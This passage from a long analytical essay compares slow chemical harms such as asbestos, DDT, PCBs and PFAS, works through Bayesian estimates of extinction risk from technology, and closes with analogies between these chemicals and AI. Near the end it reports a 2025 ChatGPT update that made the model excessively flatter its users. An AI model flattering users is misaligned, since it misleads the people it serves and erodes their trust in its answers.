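| False alarm | 4 | See below |

In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak among soldiers. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and officials stopped the program after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. American regulators were slow to allow irradiated food. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra corn against a blight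 that did far less damage than expected. Of these four cases, only saccharin involves a chemical product, and it does not build up in the body.

All four substances in this history appear among the 88 cases. Hansen and Tickner judged the risks from DDT, PCBs and asbestos in schools to be real, and considered it undecided whether Teflon harms people's health. These findings are the most secure result of the review, and they are embarrassing for the critics who compiled the original lists.

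The low count of false alarms is less certain. When Hansen and colleagues first published the analysis in 2007, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that they had classed uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical links as causes. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. In some cases they were slower to call a risk real. For example, they left polybrominated biphenyls undecided, although governments had already put one of these flame retardants on the Stockholm list.

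The share of false alarms also depends a good deal on the burden of proof. A case counts as a false alarm only if scientists are confident that there is no harm, which they rarely are. At the time of the review, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed just one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Four false alarms in 88 cases is under 5 percent. If we count only the false alarms and the 28 real risks, the share is four in 32, or one in eight. If every undecided case turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on all of them, it would be 36 in 64, or more than half.

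The definition also leaves out alarms that caused harm without leading to regulation. No government restricted the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine over autism, but British vaccination rates fell because parents were frightened. A "real" risk can also provoke a disproportionate response, which this method was not designed to detect.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their evidence cannot support a comparison of rates. They began with cases that critics had chosen to complain about, much as historians of pollution begin with disasters. Measuring how often precaution is unnecessary would require checking every precautionary rule from some period, including forgotten ones, to see whether the hazard was real.

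### How many separate cases are there?

The four cases are weaker evidence of a pattern if they are not independent. DDT and PCBs are both chlorine compounds that dissolve in fat, and both owe much of their notoriety to the electron capture detector, which James Lovelock invented in the late 1950s. The detector responds very strongly to chlorine, and by attaching it to gas chromatographs, chemists could measure traces of DDT almost anywhere. Jensen came across PCBs while he was measuring DDT, and Lovelock later used his detector to find CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. A persistent pollutant without chlorine would have been much easier to miss, so the list of known pollutants partly reflects what the equipment could detect.

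PFAS are also halogen compounds, but their fluorine makes them behave differently in the body, and chemists needed different instruments to detect them in wildlife. Asbestos is the most independent case because it shares none of this chemistry and nobody needed such instruments to find its victims.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much a set of similar cases is worth:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

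Here n is the number of cases and r is the average correlation between them. With four cases, the effective number of independent cases is 2.5 if r is 0.2 and 1.6 if r is 0.5. Nobody can measure r for four histories, but they seem closer to two independent cases than to four.

The overlap matters most for conclusions about chemistry, such as the danger of chlorine compounds that dissolve in fat. It matters less for the long delay between warning and restriction, because asbestos has different chemistry and was also restricted long after the first warnings. But all four substances spread through the same industrial countries in the same century, and those countries generally required whoever alleged harm to prove it. The evidence that manufacturers withheld what they knew comes largely from lawsuits, so an industry that nobody sued may look more honest than it was.

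### Does persistence predict trouble?

In all four cases, industry sold a long-lasting material in bulk, for a purpose people had good reason to value, before anyone had properly tested it for slow effects. Somebody then raised an alarm years before governments imposed major restrictions.

Other features are not shared by all four. DDT, PCBs and some PFAS travel around the world and become more concentrated up food chains, but asbestos does neither. There is strong evidence that makers of PFAS withheld damaging findings, and good evidence that makers of asbestos and PCBs did, but DDT's worst effects surprised its makers too. Deaths are well documented only for asbestos. Recovery also varied, with ospreys coming back within decades but asbestos deaths in Britain continuing long after the ban.

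Features shared by every bad case may also be common in the good ones. Glass, for example, is highly valued, used in bulk and persists for centuries without harming anyone. Using persistence alone as a warning sign would therefore raise many false alarms. It would also miss many harmful chemicals, such as parathion, which breaks down fairly fast but still killed large numbers of birds.

Glass wool is a better test, because builders use it for much the same purpose as asbestos and people can inhale its fibers too. Ordinary insulation wool fibers dissolve in the lungs far faster than asbestos does. Partly for this reason, the International Agency for Research on Cancer removed such wool from its "possibly carcinogenic" category in 2002, but kept some more durable man-made fibers there. So for materials that get into the body, persistence does seem to help predict harm.

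When little else is known about a chemical, its persistence is a much better guide to how long a mistake would last than to whether selling it is a mistake. A company can measure persistence, or at least estimate it from the molecule, before selling the chemical. It is harder to know in advance whether the chemical will get into living things and what it will do there. For PFOA and for DDE, which thins eggshells, even the standard animal tests could have given the wrong answer.

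## How the harms compare with a catastrophe

Asbestos falls far short of the stricter of the two thresholds in Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, but arguably meets the looser one. The strict list contains events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity in less than ten years, and has 11 entries since 1500, or about two a century. The looser list contains events that killed at least 0.1 percent, however long they lasted, and has 51 entries since 1500.

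Neither list includes technological disasters, which Steinhardt set aside as too small. Catalogs of such disasters usually record explosions, crashes and burst dams, each with a date and a place, so asbestos was probably never considered. The lists also seem to be missing some smaller events. Based on the frequency of the largest fast events, Steinhardt's formula predicts an event that kills 0.1 percent of humanity about every five years, but the data contain one about every twelve years. One explanation Steinhardt offers is that people underreport less severe events.

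### Asbestos against the two thresholds

The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion, so a strict catastrophe starting today would have to kill 82 million people in under ten years. At Girardi and colleagues' rate for 2023, workplace asbestos exposure would kill 2.3 million people in ten years, or 0.03 percent of humanity. Takala's highest figure, about 304,000 deaths a year, would mean about 3 million deaths in ten years, roughly one twenty-seventh of the 82 million.

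Deaths from occupational asbestos between 1990 and 2019 may or may not be enough on their own to pass the looser threshold. Miao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Global, regional, and national burden of non-communicable diseases attributable to occupational asbestos*, estimate 144,480 deaths in 1990 and 239,330 in 2019. If annual deaths rose in a straight line between those years, the total was about 5.8 million, or 0.11 percent of the 1990 world population of about 5.3 billion. The low ends of the two estimates give 0.08 percent and the high ends 0.14 percent, a range that includes the threshold.

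For the whole century, a rough method is to start from the amount of asbestos people used. Furuya, Chimed-Ochir and colleagues (2018), in *Global Asbestos Disaster*, divided world consumption in the peak year of 1980, about 4.7 million metric tons, by an estimated 255,000 deaths in 2016. The result is a little over 18 tons per death, which they round to 20. Virta (2006), in *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003*, puts total production over that period at about 181 million tons. At 20 tons per death, that is about 9 million deaths, some of them still to come. Our World in Data's *Population Growth* gives a world population of 1.6 billion in 1900, so asbestos passes the looser threshold more than five times over:

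| Deaths counted | Number | Population at the start | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years at the 2023 rate | 2.3 million | 8.2 billion | 0.03% |
| 1990–2019 | 5.8 million | 5.3 billion | 0.11% |
| All deaths from asbestos produced 1900–2003 | 9 million | 1.6 billion | 0.57% |

The rule of 20 tons is crude. It compares one year's use with one year's deaths, although people who died in 2016 had breathed the dust over many years, most of which had lower consumption than 1980. It also doesn't account for how dusty the work was. But even if it were wrong by a factor of five, the total would still exceed 0.1 percent of the 1900 population.

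If anything, 9 million looks low. Adding seven more years at the 2023 rate to the 5.8 million deaths between 1990 and 2019 gives 7.4 million by the end of 2026. That leaves 1.6 million for all deaths before 1990 and after 2026, and another seven years at the current rate would reach that number. The two methods aren't independent, however, since both rely on similar models of how many lung cancers asbestos causes.

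Dividing deaths by the population at the start of an event makes long events look larger, because the population grows while the deaths accumulate. Nine million deaths are 0.11 percent of today's population, barely over the threshold.

### Is a century of exposure one event?

Steinhardt's looser list has no time limit, so duration alone cannot disqualify asbestos. Working notes in Steinhardt's draft *Base Rates for Catastrophe* count the third plague pandemic (1855 to 1960, 13 million deaths) and HIV/AIDS (1981 to 2023) as single events. Asbestos has as good a claim to be one event, because the deaths have a common cause, began when industry started mining the mineral in bulk, and will end some decades after people stop using it.

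The same notes include doubts about very long events. In their estimate, the Mongol conquests killed about 9 percent of humanity, but this averages roughly 0.3 percent every five years over the 133 years in which most of the fighting took place. By the same calculation, asbestos kills 0.014 percent of humanity every five years.

A stronger reason for caution is that anyone who counts asbestos as a catastrophe has to count cars and cigarettes as well. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, or about 0.1 percent of humanity every seven years. Tobacco kills more than 7 million a year, which is close to the strict threshold of 1 percent every decade. Some people would accept this and conclude that manufactured products never had a clean record. Others would call a steady toll of this kind a public health problem, and use "catastrophe" only for something that overwhelms a society's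 ability to cope.

Asbestos has not overwhelmed any country. Miao and colleagues attribute about 0.4 percent of the world's deaths to it, and deaths among men peak between the ages of 75 and 79. Hospitals and pension funds can absorb losses like these, but no city could absorb the Black Death, which killed 27 percent of humanity in seven years. Still, the 2019 figures for asbestos work out to about 17 years of healthy life lost per death.

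Asbestos is rightly absent from the list if the purpose is to estimate how likely civilization is to break down within a decade, but it belongs there if the purpose is to judge whether a technology can kill as many people as history's great disasters. The Deccan famine of 1630–1632 is on the strict list with 7 million deaths. Asbestos will probably kill more people than that, though out of a much larger population.

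### Why the other three have no death toll

Researchers can estimate a death toll for asbestos only because they can infer from mesothelioma cases how many people were exposed. DDT, PCBs and PFAS cause no equivalent disease, and by the time anyone looked for their effects, almost everyone had some of each in their body.

Suppose that PFAS raised everyone's risk of death by half a percent. About 60 million people die each year, so that would be around 300,000 extra deaths a year, more than asbestos causes. Researchers would have no unexposed population to compare with, and even with one, differences in smoking or income would hide an effect of that size. The 8 percent excess in deaths in the contaminated towns of the Veneto was 16 times as large, and its cause is still uncertain. There is no evidence that PFAS kill 300,000 people a year, but the lack of a known death toll is weak evidence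 about whether the true number is closer to zero or to the toll from asbestos.

A count of deaths would also leave out most of the known damage:

| Substance | Deaths | Best-documented other harm | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | About 9 million from use up to 2003 | Scarred lungs | Fewer fires |
| DDT | No reliable estimate | Collapse of bird populations | Millions of people saved from malaria and typhus |
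| PCBs | No reliable estimate | Two mass poisonings; harm to children's development | Fewer electrical fires |
| PFAS | No reliable estimate | Weaker response to vaccines; polluted drinking water | Firefighting foam, implants, chipmaking |

There is no agreed way to weigh some of these harms against deaths. Lists of disaster casualties don't include children who score a few points lower on a test because of PCBs, or killer whales that never breed. Cleanup costs are easier to add up because they are already in money, and economists can assign a monetary value to deaths too. Furuya and colleagues use the European Commission's value of 4 million euros for a cancer death. They also note that asbestos powder sold in Asia for 38 cents a kilogram, so the 20 tons they associate with one death would have cost $7,600.

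Benefits complicate the count further, especially for DDT. It almost certainly saved far more people than it killed, if it killed any, and nobody would call it a catastrophe for humans. But a net total leaves out the option governments had to stop spraying farms and keep spraying the insides of houses, which would have spared many of the birds and kept most of the benefit against malaria.

### Falling sperm counts

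None of the four could have wiped out humanity by killing adults with cancer, because most of the victims had already had their children. A slow chemical harm could more plausibly threaten the species by impairing reproduction, which is why reports of falling sperm counts have attracted so much attention.

In 2017, Hagai Levine, an epidemiologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and colleagues published *Temporal trends in sperm count*, the best-known analysis of the subject. They combined 185 studies of 42,935 men who gave samples between 1973 and 2011. Among Western men not selected for their fertility, the average concentration fell from 99 to 47 million sperm per milliliter, a drop of 52 percent. In 2022 the team added newer studies and more from Asia, Africa and Latin America, bringing the total to 223 studies and 57,168 men. Worldwide, the average fell from 101 million in 1973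 to 49 million in 2018, and the decline seemed to speed up after 2000.

Extending the 2017 trend in a straight line brings the average to zero around 2045, a date that many newspapers repeated. The 2022 figures give about 2060, partly because they cover more of the world. Neither date means much, because both assume that the decline follows a straight line. If the count instead falls by a constant percentage each year, the same data imply that it halves every 43 years and never reaches zero.

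Critics doubt that the fall is as large as it looks. Technicians count sperm by hand under a microscope, and laboratories have improved their training and quality control since the 1970s. Levine's team included only studies that used the same type of counting chamber, but could not correct for how carefully technicians used it. Few men agree to give a sample, and those who do may differ from the rest in ways that change over time. Studies in which one laboratory tests the same kind of men year after year avoid some of these problems. In one Danish study of nearly 5,000 young men in Copenhagen, the median concentration rose slightly between 1996 and 2010, from 43 to 48 million.

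Marion Boulicault and colleagues raised a different objection in *The future of sperm* (2021). They argued that nobody has shown that Western men's counts in the 1970s were normal or best, and that counts may vary across times and places without harming fertility. A couple's chance of conceiving rises with sperm concentration up to roughly 40 or 50 million per milliliter and then levels off, so a fall from 200 million to 100 million would matter little. But the objection is less reassuring about further declines, because the current average of 49 million is close to the point where they would start to reduce the chance of conceiving, and many men are already below it.

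The evidence linking particular chemicals to the decline in sperm counts is weaker than the evidence for the decline itself. Levine's analyses measured no chemicals. Industrial chemicals can damage sperm. In 1977 men who made the pesticide DBCP at a plant in California noticed that few of them were fathering children, and tests found that many had little or no sperm. DDE blocks male hormones in rats, and several studies associate PCBs with sperm that swim poorly. Results for PFAS are mixed. Obesity, smoking and lack of exercise could also explain part of a decline.

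The timing is evidence against DDT and PCBs as the main cause of the decline in sperm counts. Many of the men who gave samples in 2018 were born in the late 1980s and 1990s, when levels of both chemicals in rich countries had been falling for years. If exposure before birth were responsible, the decline should have slowed, but Levine's team found that it sped up. PFAS are harder to rule out this way, because blood levels peaked around 2000 and boys born then were only just reaching adulthood when the data end. Chemicals still in heavy use, such as the phthalates that soften plastics, fit the dates better, but this is weak evidence because so much else changed too.

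Even a real and continuing decline in sperm counts would be unlikely to cause human extinction. The world's population has grown by more than half since 1987, when it was 5 billion (Our World in Data, 2025). The Census Bureau expects it to peak at 10.6 billion in 2092, and demographers attribute the expected fall after that mainly to people choosing to have fewer children. Doctors can also fertilize an egg with a single sperm. Widespread infertility would cause great misery and expense long before it threatened the species' survival, and people would notice it within a few years of trying to conceive.

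### The boundary for novel entities

In 2022 Linn Persson and colleagues announced that humanity had crossed the planetary boundary for novel entities, the category that includes synthetic chemicals and plastics. Their paper, *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, argued that production and releases are growing at a pace that "outstrips the global capacity for assessment and monitoring." Chemical production has increased about fiftyfold since 1950. The paper did not identify another chemical that met the three conditions Persson had earlier helped write for a planet-wide chemical threat.

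In *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (2023), Katherine Richardson and colleagues measure this by the share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing, and they set the boundary at zero. The world is over that boundary. They report that about 80 percent of chemicals registered in the European Union had been in use for at least ten years without a safety assessment.

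A boundary of zero is easy to cross, and manufacturers crossed it in the nineteenth century when they began selling untested synthetic dyes. The measure also treats an untested chemical that harms nobody the same as an untested CFC. Crossing the boundary therefore means only that nobody can rule out that pollution has begun to destabilize the Earth, even though the word "boundary" might suggest that it has. This uncertainty weakens the premise that people would know by now about any great harm.

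Whether a single group of chemicals has crossed its boundary can depend just as much on where that boundary is set. Cousins and colleagues argued in 2022 that PFAS had crossed theirs, partly because rain contained more PFOA than US health advice allowed in drinking water. On the Tibetan Plateau, far from any factory, rain contained about 0.055 parts per trillion of PFOA, 14 times the EPA's interim advice that year. The legal limit the EPA set in 2024 is 4 parts per trillion, about 70 times the level in that rain.

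CFCs are better evidence that a slow chemical harm can threaten life everywhere. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA modeled what would have happened if nobody had restricted CFCs, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. Paul Crutzen pointed out in his Nobel lecture that it could have been much worse, because bromine destroys ozone nearly 100 times as efficiently as chlorine, by his figure. Chemists had chosen chlorine for reasons unrelated to ozone, and if they had built refrigerants around bromine instead, there might have been an ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, by the 1970s, before scientists knew what to look for.

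### Which claims the harms touch

DDT, PCBs, asbestos and PFAS don't contradict the claim that no technology has caused human extinction. None of them came close to causing it, and the evidence on sperm counts doesn't change that. But the claim is less reassuring because the ozone layer was saved partly by luck.

The claim about sudden mass death also holds, because even the highest estimate of asbestos deaths is far below 1 percent of humanity in a decade. But people who defend technology's safety record often leave out "sudden" and say that no technology has killed on a catastrophic scale. If the threshold for a catastrophe is 0.1 percent of humanity and a century of deaths can count as one event, asbestos is a counterexample.

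These cases most weaken the boldest claim, that people notice technological harms and fix them in time. Asbestos refutes it, because use kept growing for decades after governments had good evidence of harm. PCBs and PFAS also count against it, because they are still in the environment, while DDT comes closest to a success.

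## What delayed harms do to the odds

No technology has wiped out humanity, so the observed rate of extinction per technology is zero. That rate is a poor forecast for the next technology, because a short clean record can easily be luck. If every major technology had a 5 percent chance of ending humanity, ten in a row would still pass without an extinction 60 percent of the time. A much longer record would be more informative, but there have been too few world-changing technologies to provide one. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that if an event has a 1-in-200 chance of occurring in each trial, the chance that it never occurs in 1,000 trials is less than 1 percent.

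### Turning zero extinctions into an estimate

Statisticians often handle this problem with a prior, a starting belief about the unknown rate that they then update with the record. The Beta prior has two numbers, a and b. After n trials with r catastrophes, the estimated chance of a catastrophe in the next trial is:

estimate = (a + r) / (a + b + n)

Choosing a and b in a beta prior is like claiming to have already seen a events in a + b trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A common choice, the Jeffreys prior, sets both numbers to 0.5, as if half a catastrophe had already happened in one trial. After n technologies with no catastrophe, the estimated chance that the next one causes a catastrophe is 0.5/(n + 1). That is 50 percent with no record, 4.5 percent after ten technologies and 0.5 percent after a hundred.

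In 2023 Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used this formula to estimate the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction. The inventions came from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. Freitas-Groff picked out those for which it seemed possible to tell a story ending in something like extinction, and counted them both singly and by category. A third count started from the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly claim could cause extinction, and used it to estimate how many past inventions would have seemed as threatening. Working the formula backward gives the number of inventions behind each estimate:

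| Method of counting | Inventions | Chance of extinction within 50 years | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Categories of threatening inventions | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Estimate from emerging technologies | about 7 | 6.33% | 49% |

The weighted mean of the three estimates is 3.94 percent. The upper limit is set so that, if the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would have less than a 1 percent chance of occurring.

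Freitas-Groff warns that judging which inventions would have seemed threatening is subjective, and that the estimates depend heavily on the prior because nobody has observed a human extinction. Freitas-Groff also thinks the estimates are probably too high because they ignore everything else people know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

Using the upper limit as the forecast can make a danger look smaller, even when the aim is caution. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Casey's chance of having the disorder was 1.8 percent when calculated with an upper limit for the test's false-alarm rate, and 5.3 percent with the average estimate.

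### Recent technologies as partial trials

The formula gives a five-year-old technology as much weight as the printing press, which is a mistake if harm can take decades to appear. Statisticians call a case right-censored when observation stops before its outcome could appear.

The same problem arose early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On February 14, 2020, dividing deaths by confirmed cases in Hubei, the Chinese province where the outbreak began, gave a fatality rate of 2.5 percent. But many patients had only recently fallen ill, and some of them would die later. *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* (Kobayashi, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that correcting for this delay raised the estimate to 18 percent, with a range of 11 to 81 percent. *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time* gives a formula for the correction, which multiplies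 each day's cases by the share of eventual deaths that would normally have occurred by the date of the estimate.

Technologies can be weighted in the same way:

effective trials = the sum of F for all the technologies on the list

F is the chance that, if a technology is going to cause a catastrophe, it would have done so by its present age.

Suppose ten technologies have had no catastrophes. If all ten have been in use long enough for any catastrophe to appear, they count as ten trials, and the estimate for the next technology is 0.5/11, or about 4.5 percent. If only five have been in use that long, and F is 0.2 for the other five, the list counts as 5 + (5 × 0.2) = 6 trials, and the estimate rises to 0.5/7, or about 7.1 percent. Adding fractions of trials is an approximation that works best when the true rate is low. An exact calculation with the same prior gives 7.3 percent.

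An F of 0.2 is realistic for a harm as slow as mesothelioma. *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom* gives the delay for each of the 329 cases diagnosed by the end of 2008. Of these, 15 appeared within 20 years of the person starting work there, 46 within 25 years and 89 within 30. A fifth of the known cases therefore took about 27 years to appear, and the true figure is longer because more cases were still to come. On that schedule, a technology introduced in 1999 would count as about a fifth of a trial today.

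Forecasters can draw such a curve for asbestos only because they have seen the disease, so they can only guess F for a harm that nobody has seen yet. Even the asbestos curve is hard to extend. Researchers fitted three models to the 84 mesothelioma deaths they knew of among Wittenoom's men by 1986. The models predicted totals of 297, 371 and 509 by the end of 2008, and the actual number was 302.

The correction changes the estimated risk of extinction less than it changed the estimated fatality rate of COVID-19. Doctors in Hubei had already recorded deaths, so shrinking the denominator multiplied the estimate by seven. Because no extinctions have occurred, the correction can only remove some of the reassurance that the safety record provides. Excluding all five recent technologies in the illustration would raise the estimate only to 8.3 percent.

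The effect of delayed harms also depends on what share of the listed inventions is recent. Freitas-Groff estimated the risk over an invention's first ten years and over its first fifty. The ten-year estimates used up to 91 inventions and the fifty-year estimates up to 81, presumably because fewer inventions are 50 years old. The weighted mean was 3.63 percent for ten years and 3.94 percent for fifty. Most inventions on that list are old, so delay makes much less difference there than in the illustration.

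### What happens when the chemicals join the list

Someone who wants to challenge technology's clean record might cite DDT, PCBs, asbestos and PFAS. Counting them raises the estimated rate of serious global damage but lowers the estimated rate of extinction, because humanity survived all four.

Suppose that the ten technologies in the illustration did no serious global damage, and that each of the four substances did. The four have been in use for at least 75 years, so they count as full trials here. The table uses the Jeffreys prior for both outcomes:

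| List | Effective trials | Serious global damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten technologies, five of them recent | 6 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| With the four substances added | 10 | 41% | 4.5% |
| With the four counted as two independent cases | 8 | 28% | 5.6% |
| With the four and five harmless materials added | 15 | 28% | 3.1% |

Adding the four substances makes the damage estimate almost six times as high, while the extinction estimate falls back to 4.5 percent, its value before the correction for delay. Adding harmless materials such as glass lowers both estimates. The damage figures are inflated because the four substances were chosen because they turned out to be harmful.

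The two columns come from separate calculations, but one calculation can cover both. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes a rule for several possible outcomes, which estimates the chance of each by adding one to its count and dividing by the number of trials plus the number of outcomes. With three outcomes (no serious damage, serious damage and extinction), adding the four substances raises the chance of serious damage from 11 to 38 percent and lowers the chance of extinction from 11 to 7.7 percent.

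This fall in the extinction estimate depends on counting a disaster that humanity survived the same as a technology that did no harm. If extinction usually results from serious damage that gets out of control, frequent damage is a reason for concern. A forecaster could estimate the chance of serious damage and the chance that such damage leads to extinction, then multiply the two. With the Jeffreys prior for both, the estimate rises slightly, from 3.6 percent (7.1 percent × 50 percent) before adding the four substances to 4.1 percent (41 percent × 10 percent) afterward.

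The simpler count seems to suit asbestos better, since scarred lungs are not a step toward extinction. The two-step version suits CFCs better, because a worse choice of refrigerant could have destroyed much more of the ozone layer. In both versions, the four substances change the extinction estimate much less than the damage estimate.

### The prior matters more than the delay

With no extinctions on record, r is zero, and the top of the fraction comes entirely from the prior. Other reasonable-looking priors give very different answers for the same ten technologies:

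| Prior | Ten full trials | Six effective trials |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys (a = b = 0.5) | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| Uniform (a = b = 1) | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Half the belief on "it never happens" | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| A guess of 0.1 percent, given the weight of ten trials | 0.05% | 0.06% |

The choice of prior changes the estimate more than 150-fold, while the correction for delay multiplies it by 1.25 to 2.25.

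The uniform prior treats every possible rate as equally likely. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) favor it among the priors meant to be neutral. But under both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior, some technology is certain to cause extinction eventually if people keep inventing forever. In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed avoiding this kind of result by giving half of the starting belief to the hypothesis that an exception never occurs. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) show in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* that after n trials without an exception, this cuts the chance of one in the next trial from 1/(n + 2) to 1/(n + 2)². For ten technologies, the chance falls from 1 in 12 to 1 in 144. Half seems far too much belief to give the idea that no technology could ever cause extinction, since no known law of nature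 rules out such a technology.

Winkler and colleagues argue for using whatever relevant knowledge is available. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on medical scans, which caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The next patient's estimated risk is about 0.6 percent with a uniform prior and 0.3 percent with the Jeffreys prior, but 0.02 percent with a prior based on the known risk of an older agent. They object that the uniform and Jeffreys priors put half of their weight on rates above 50 percent, which hardly anyone believes about a medical product. The same objection applies to extinction, since hardly anyone believes that most threatening inventions would kill everyone. But for extinction there is no known rate from a comparable risk on which to base a better prior.

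The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of list. Freitas-Groff's counts of between 7 and 81 inventions give estimates that differ tenfold. Other reference classes in the same study differ even more. Over 50 years, the weighted mean is about 0.005 percent for known extinction threats such as asteroids and biological attacks, and 6.7 percent for the arrival of a newly capable species. Depending on how the classes are combined, the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

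Delay makes a risk look smaller than it is, but an incomplete list of cases can make it look larger. Kobayashi and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors had confirmed only 9.2 percent of infections in Wuhan, Hubei's capital, so the risk of death per infection was about one-eleventh of the risk per confirmed case. Leaving harmless inventions off the list exaggerates the danger of technology in the same way.

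### Could an extinction be under way unnoticed?

Treating a technology as a partial trial for extinction assumes that it could already have set extinction in motion without anyone knowing. There is little reason to think that DDT, PCBs, asbestos or PFAS could have done so, even given the reports of falling sperm counts. The correction for delay is therefore much easier to justify for serious damage than for extinction, where the rise from 4.5 to 7.1 percent is probably too large.

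Nuclear weapons are an unfinished trial for another reason. Their effects are well known after 81 years, but a nuclear war could still begin in any year. Counting them as one full trial without an extinction overstates the evidence that they are safe. For dangers like this, estimating a yearly rate makes more sense than estimating a rate per invention.

Freitas-Groff notes that long-standing natural risks can seem lower than they are, because only survivors can look back at the record, but he expects this to matter less for recent technologies. A forecaster who threw out the whole record for this reason would be left with only the prior. With the Jeffreys prior, that means a 50 percent chance of extinction from each new technology.

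### If AI is unlike earlier inventions

The formula assumes that the next technology is drawn from the same pool as past ones. Many people who worry about AI reject this assumption because they think AI has too little in common with earlier inventions.

If they are largely right, each of the ten technologies in the illustration might count as only a tenth of a trial for AI. Together they would then count as one trial, and the estimate with the Jeffreys prior would rise from 4.5 to 25 percent. The estimate rises because a less relevant record leaves it closer to the prior's 50 percent, so the rise is not evidence that AI is dangerous. With the prior based on a guess of 0.1 percent, the same discount gives about 0.09 percent. If AI is very different from earlier inventions, the count gives no reason for reassurance or alarm, and the case has to rest on evidence about AI itself.

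### Conclusions about AI that the count supports

If AI does belong with earlier inventions, the arithmetic supports three conclusions:

1. Ten or so technologies without an extinction are too few to show that the risk from AI is below a few percent. Anyone who gives a much lower figure needs a longer list or a reason to start from a lower prior.
2. The possibility of delayed harm makes the record less reassuring, but only modestly. In the illustration it roughly doubles the estimate at most, and it cannot turn a tiny risk of extinction into a large one.
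3. Serious global damage from AI is more likely than a list without the four chemicals would suggest, and considerably more likely than extinction. The 28 and 41 percent in the table come from a hand-picked list, so they are not estimates for AI.

The count cannot give the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Both the 4.5 percent in the illustration and Freitas-Groff's 3.94 percent depend on the Jeffreys prior, which assumes half an extinction before the record is considered.

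## Whether the pattern carries over to AI

Most people who compare AI to asbestos or PFAS worry that a useful technology is spreading faster than anyone can find its faults, and that it will be hard to remove afterward. They disagree about what the faults are.

### Who draws the comparison

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, compared AI to asbestos in a 2019 talk at Harvard Medical School. "I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos," he said, as quoted by Pearson in *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare*. He meant that it turns up everywhere without anyone having chosen to install it, and may have hidden bad effects that people discover too late. Zittrain calls the underlying problem "intellectual debt", which builds up when people use answers without knowing why they are right. Aspirin went on sale long before anyone could explain how it works, and machine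 learning spreads the same habit to many more fields. Systems that nobody understands can fail unexpectedly, as when MIT students changed a few pixels in a photo of a cat and Google's software identified it with complete certainty as guacamole. By 2020 Zittrain was applying the comparison to AI in health care "done wrong", according to the Berkman Klein Center, which he directed.

The writer Cory Doctorow has used asbestos to describe two problems with AI. In a passage that Go Make Things' *AI is the asbestos of the web* quotes, employers replace workers with AI that cannot do the work, and the workers have gone by the time the AI companies run out of money and switch off their models. Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026) applies the comparison to software, which needs constant upkeep because the world around it changes. For example, some apps placed any device they could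 not locate at the center of the United States, and angry strangers turned up at a house in Kansas looking for their stolen phones. Doctorow expects AI to produce code far faster than anyone can check it, leaving later generations to remove it like asbestos from walls.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which counts against Doctorow's further claim that AI cannot do software engineering. More capable AI may also make old code easier to repair, whereas asbestos is no help in removing asbestos.

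The 2026 Elicitation essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* comes closest to a claim about slow harm. It predicts that some uses of AI will do damage in small doses that add up. For example, an automated system that always ranks certain applicants a little lower can do as much harm as one that openly rejects them, without anyone noticing and complaining.

Most of the essay is about measurement. In the 1970s, American agencies got very different estimates of a chemical's risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. In 1983 a National Research Council report known as the Red Book advised them to separate the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of whether to accept it. The essay argues that AI developers could blur the two questions, because the choice of test can decide in advance whether a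 model looks fit for release.

Rob Bilott, the lawyer whose lawsuits opened DuPont's files on PFAS, discussed AI on a podcast in April 2025. The hosts introduced PFAS as a cautionary tale about slow, invisible harms, and warned that people have only one chance to get AI right before it becomes "irreversibly entangled in our society" (Center for Humane Technology, *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences*, 2025). Bilott also mentioned new rules that require companies to test chemicals before approval. The Center for Humane Technology added a note that the EPA had since announced it intended to roll them back.

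These comparisons are arguments from analogy, not evidence that AI is doing slow damage. Their strength depends on how closely AI resembles the chemicals on each feature.

### Delay

Some faults in AI show up at once, more like the damage from a computer worm than the harm from asbestos. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. People complained within hours, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

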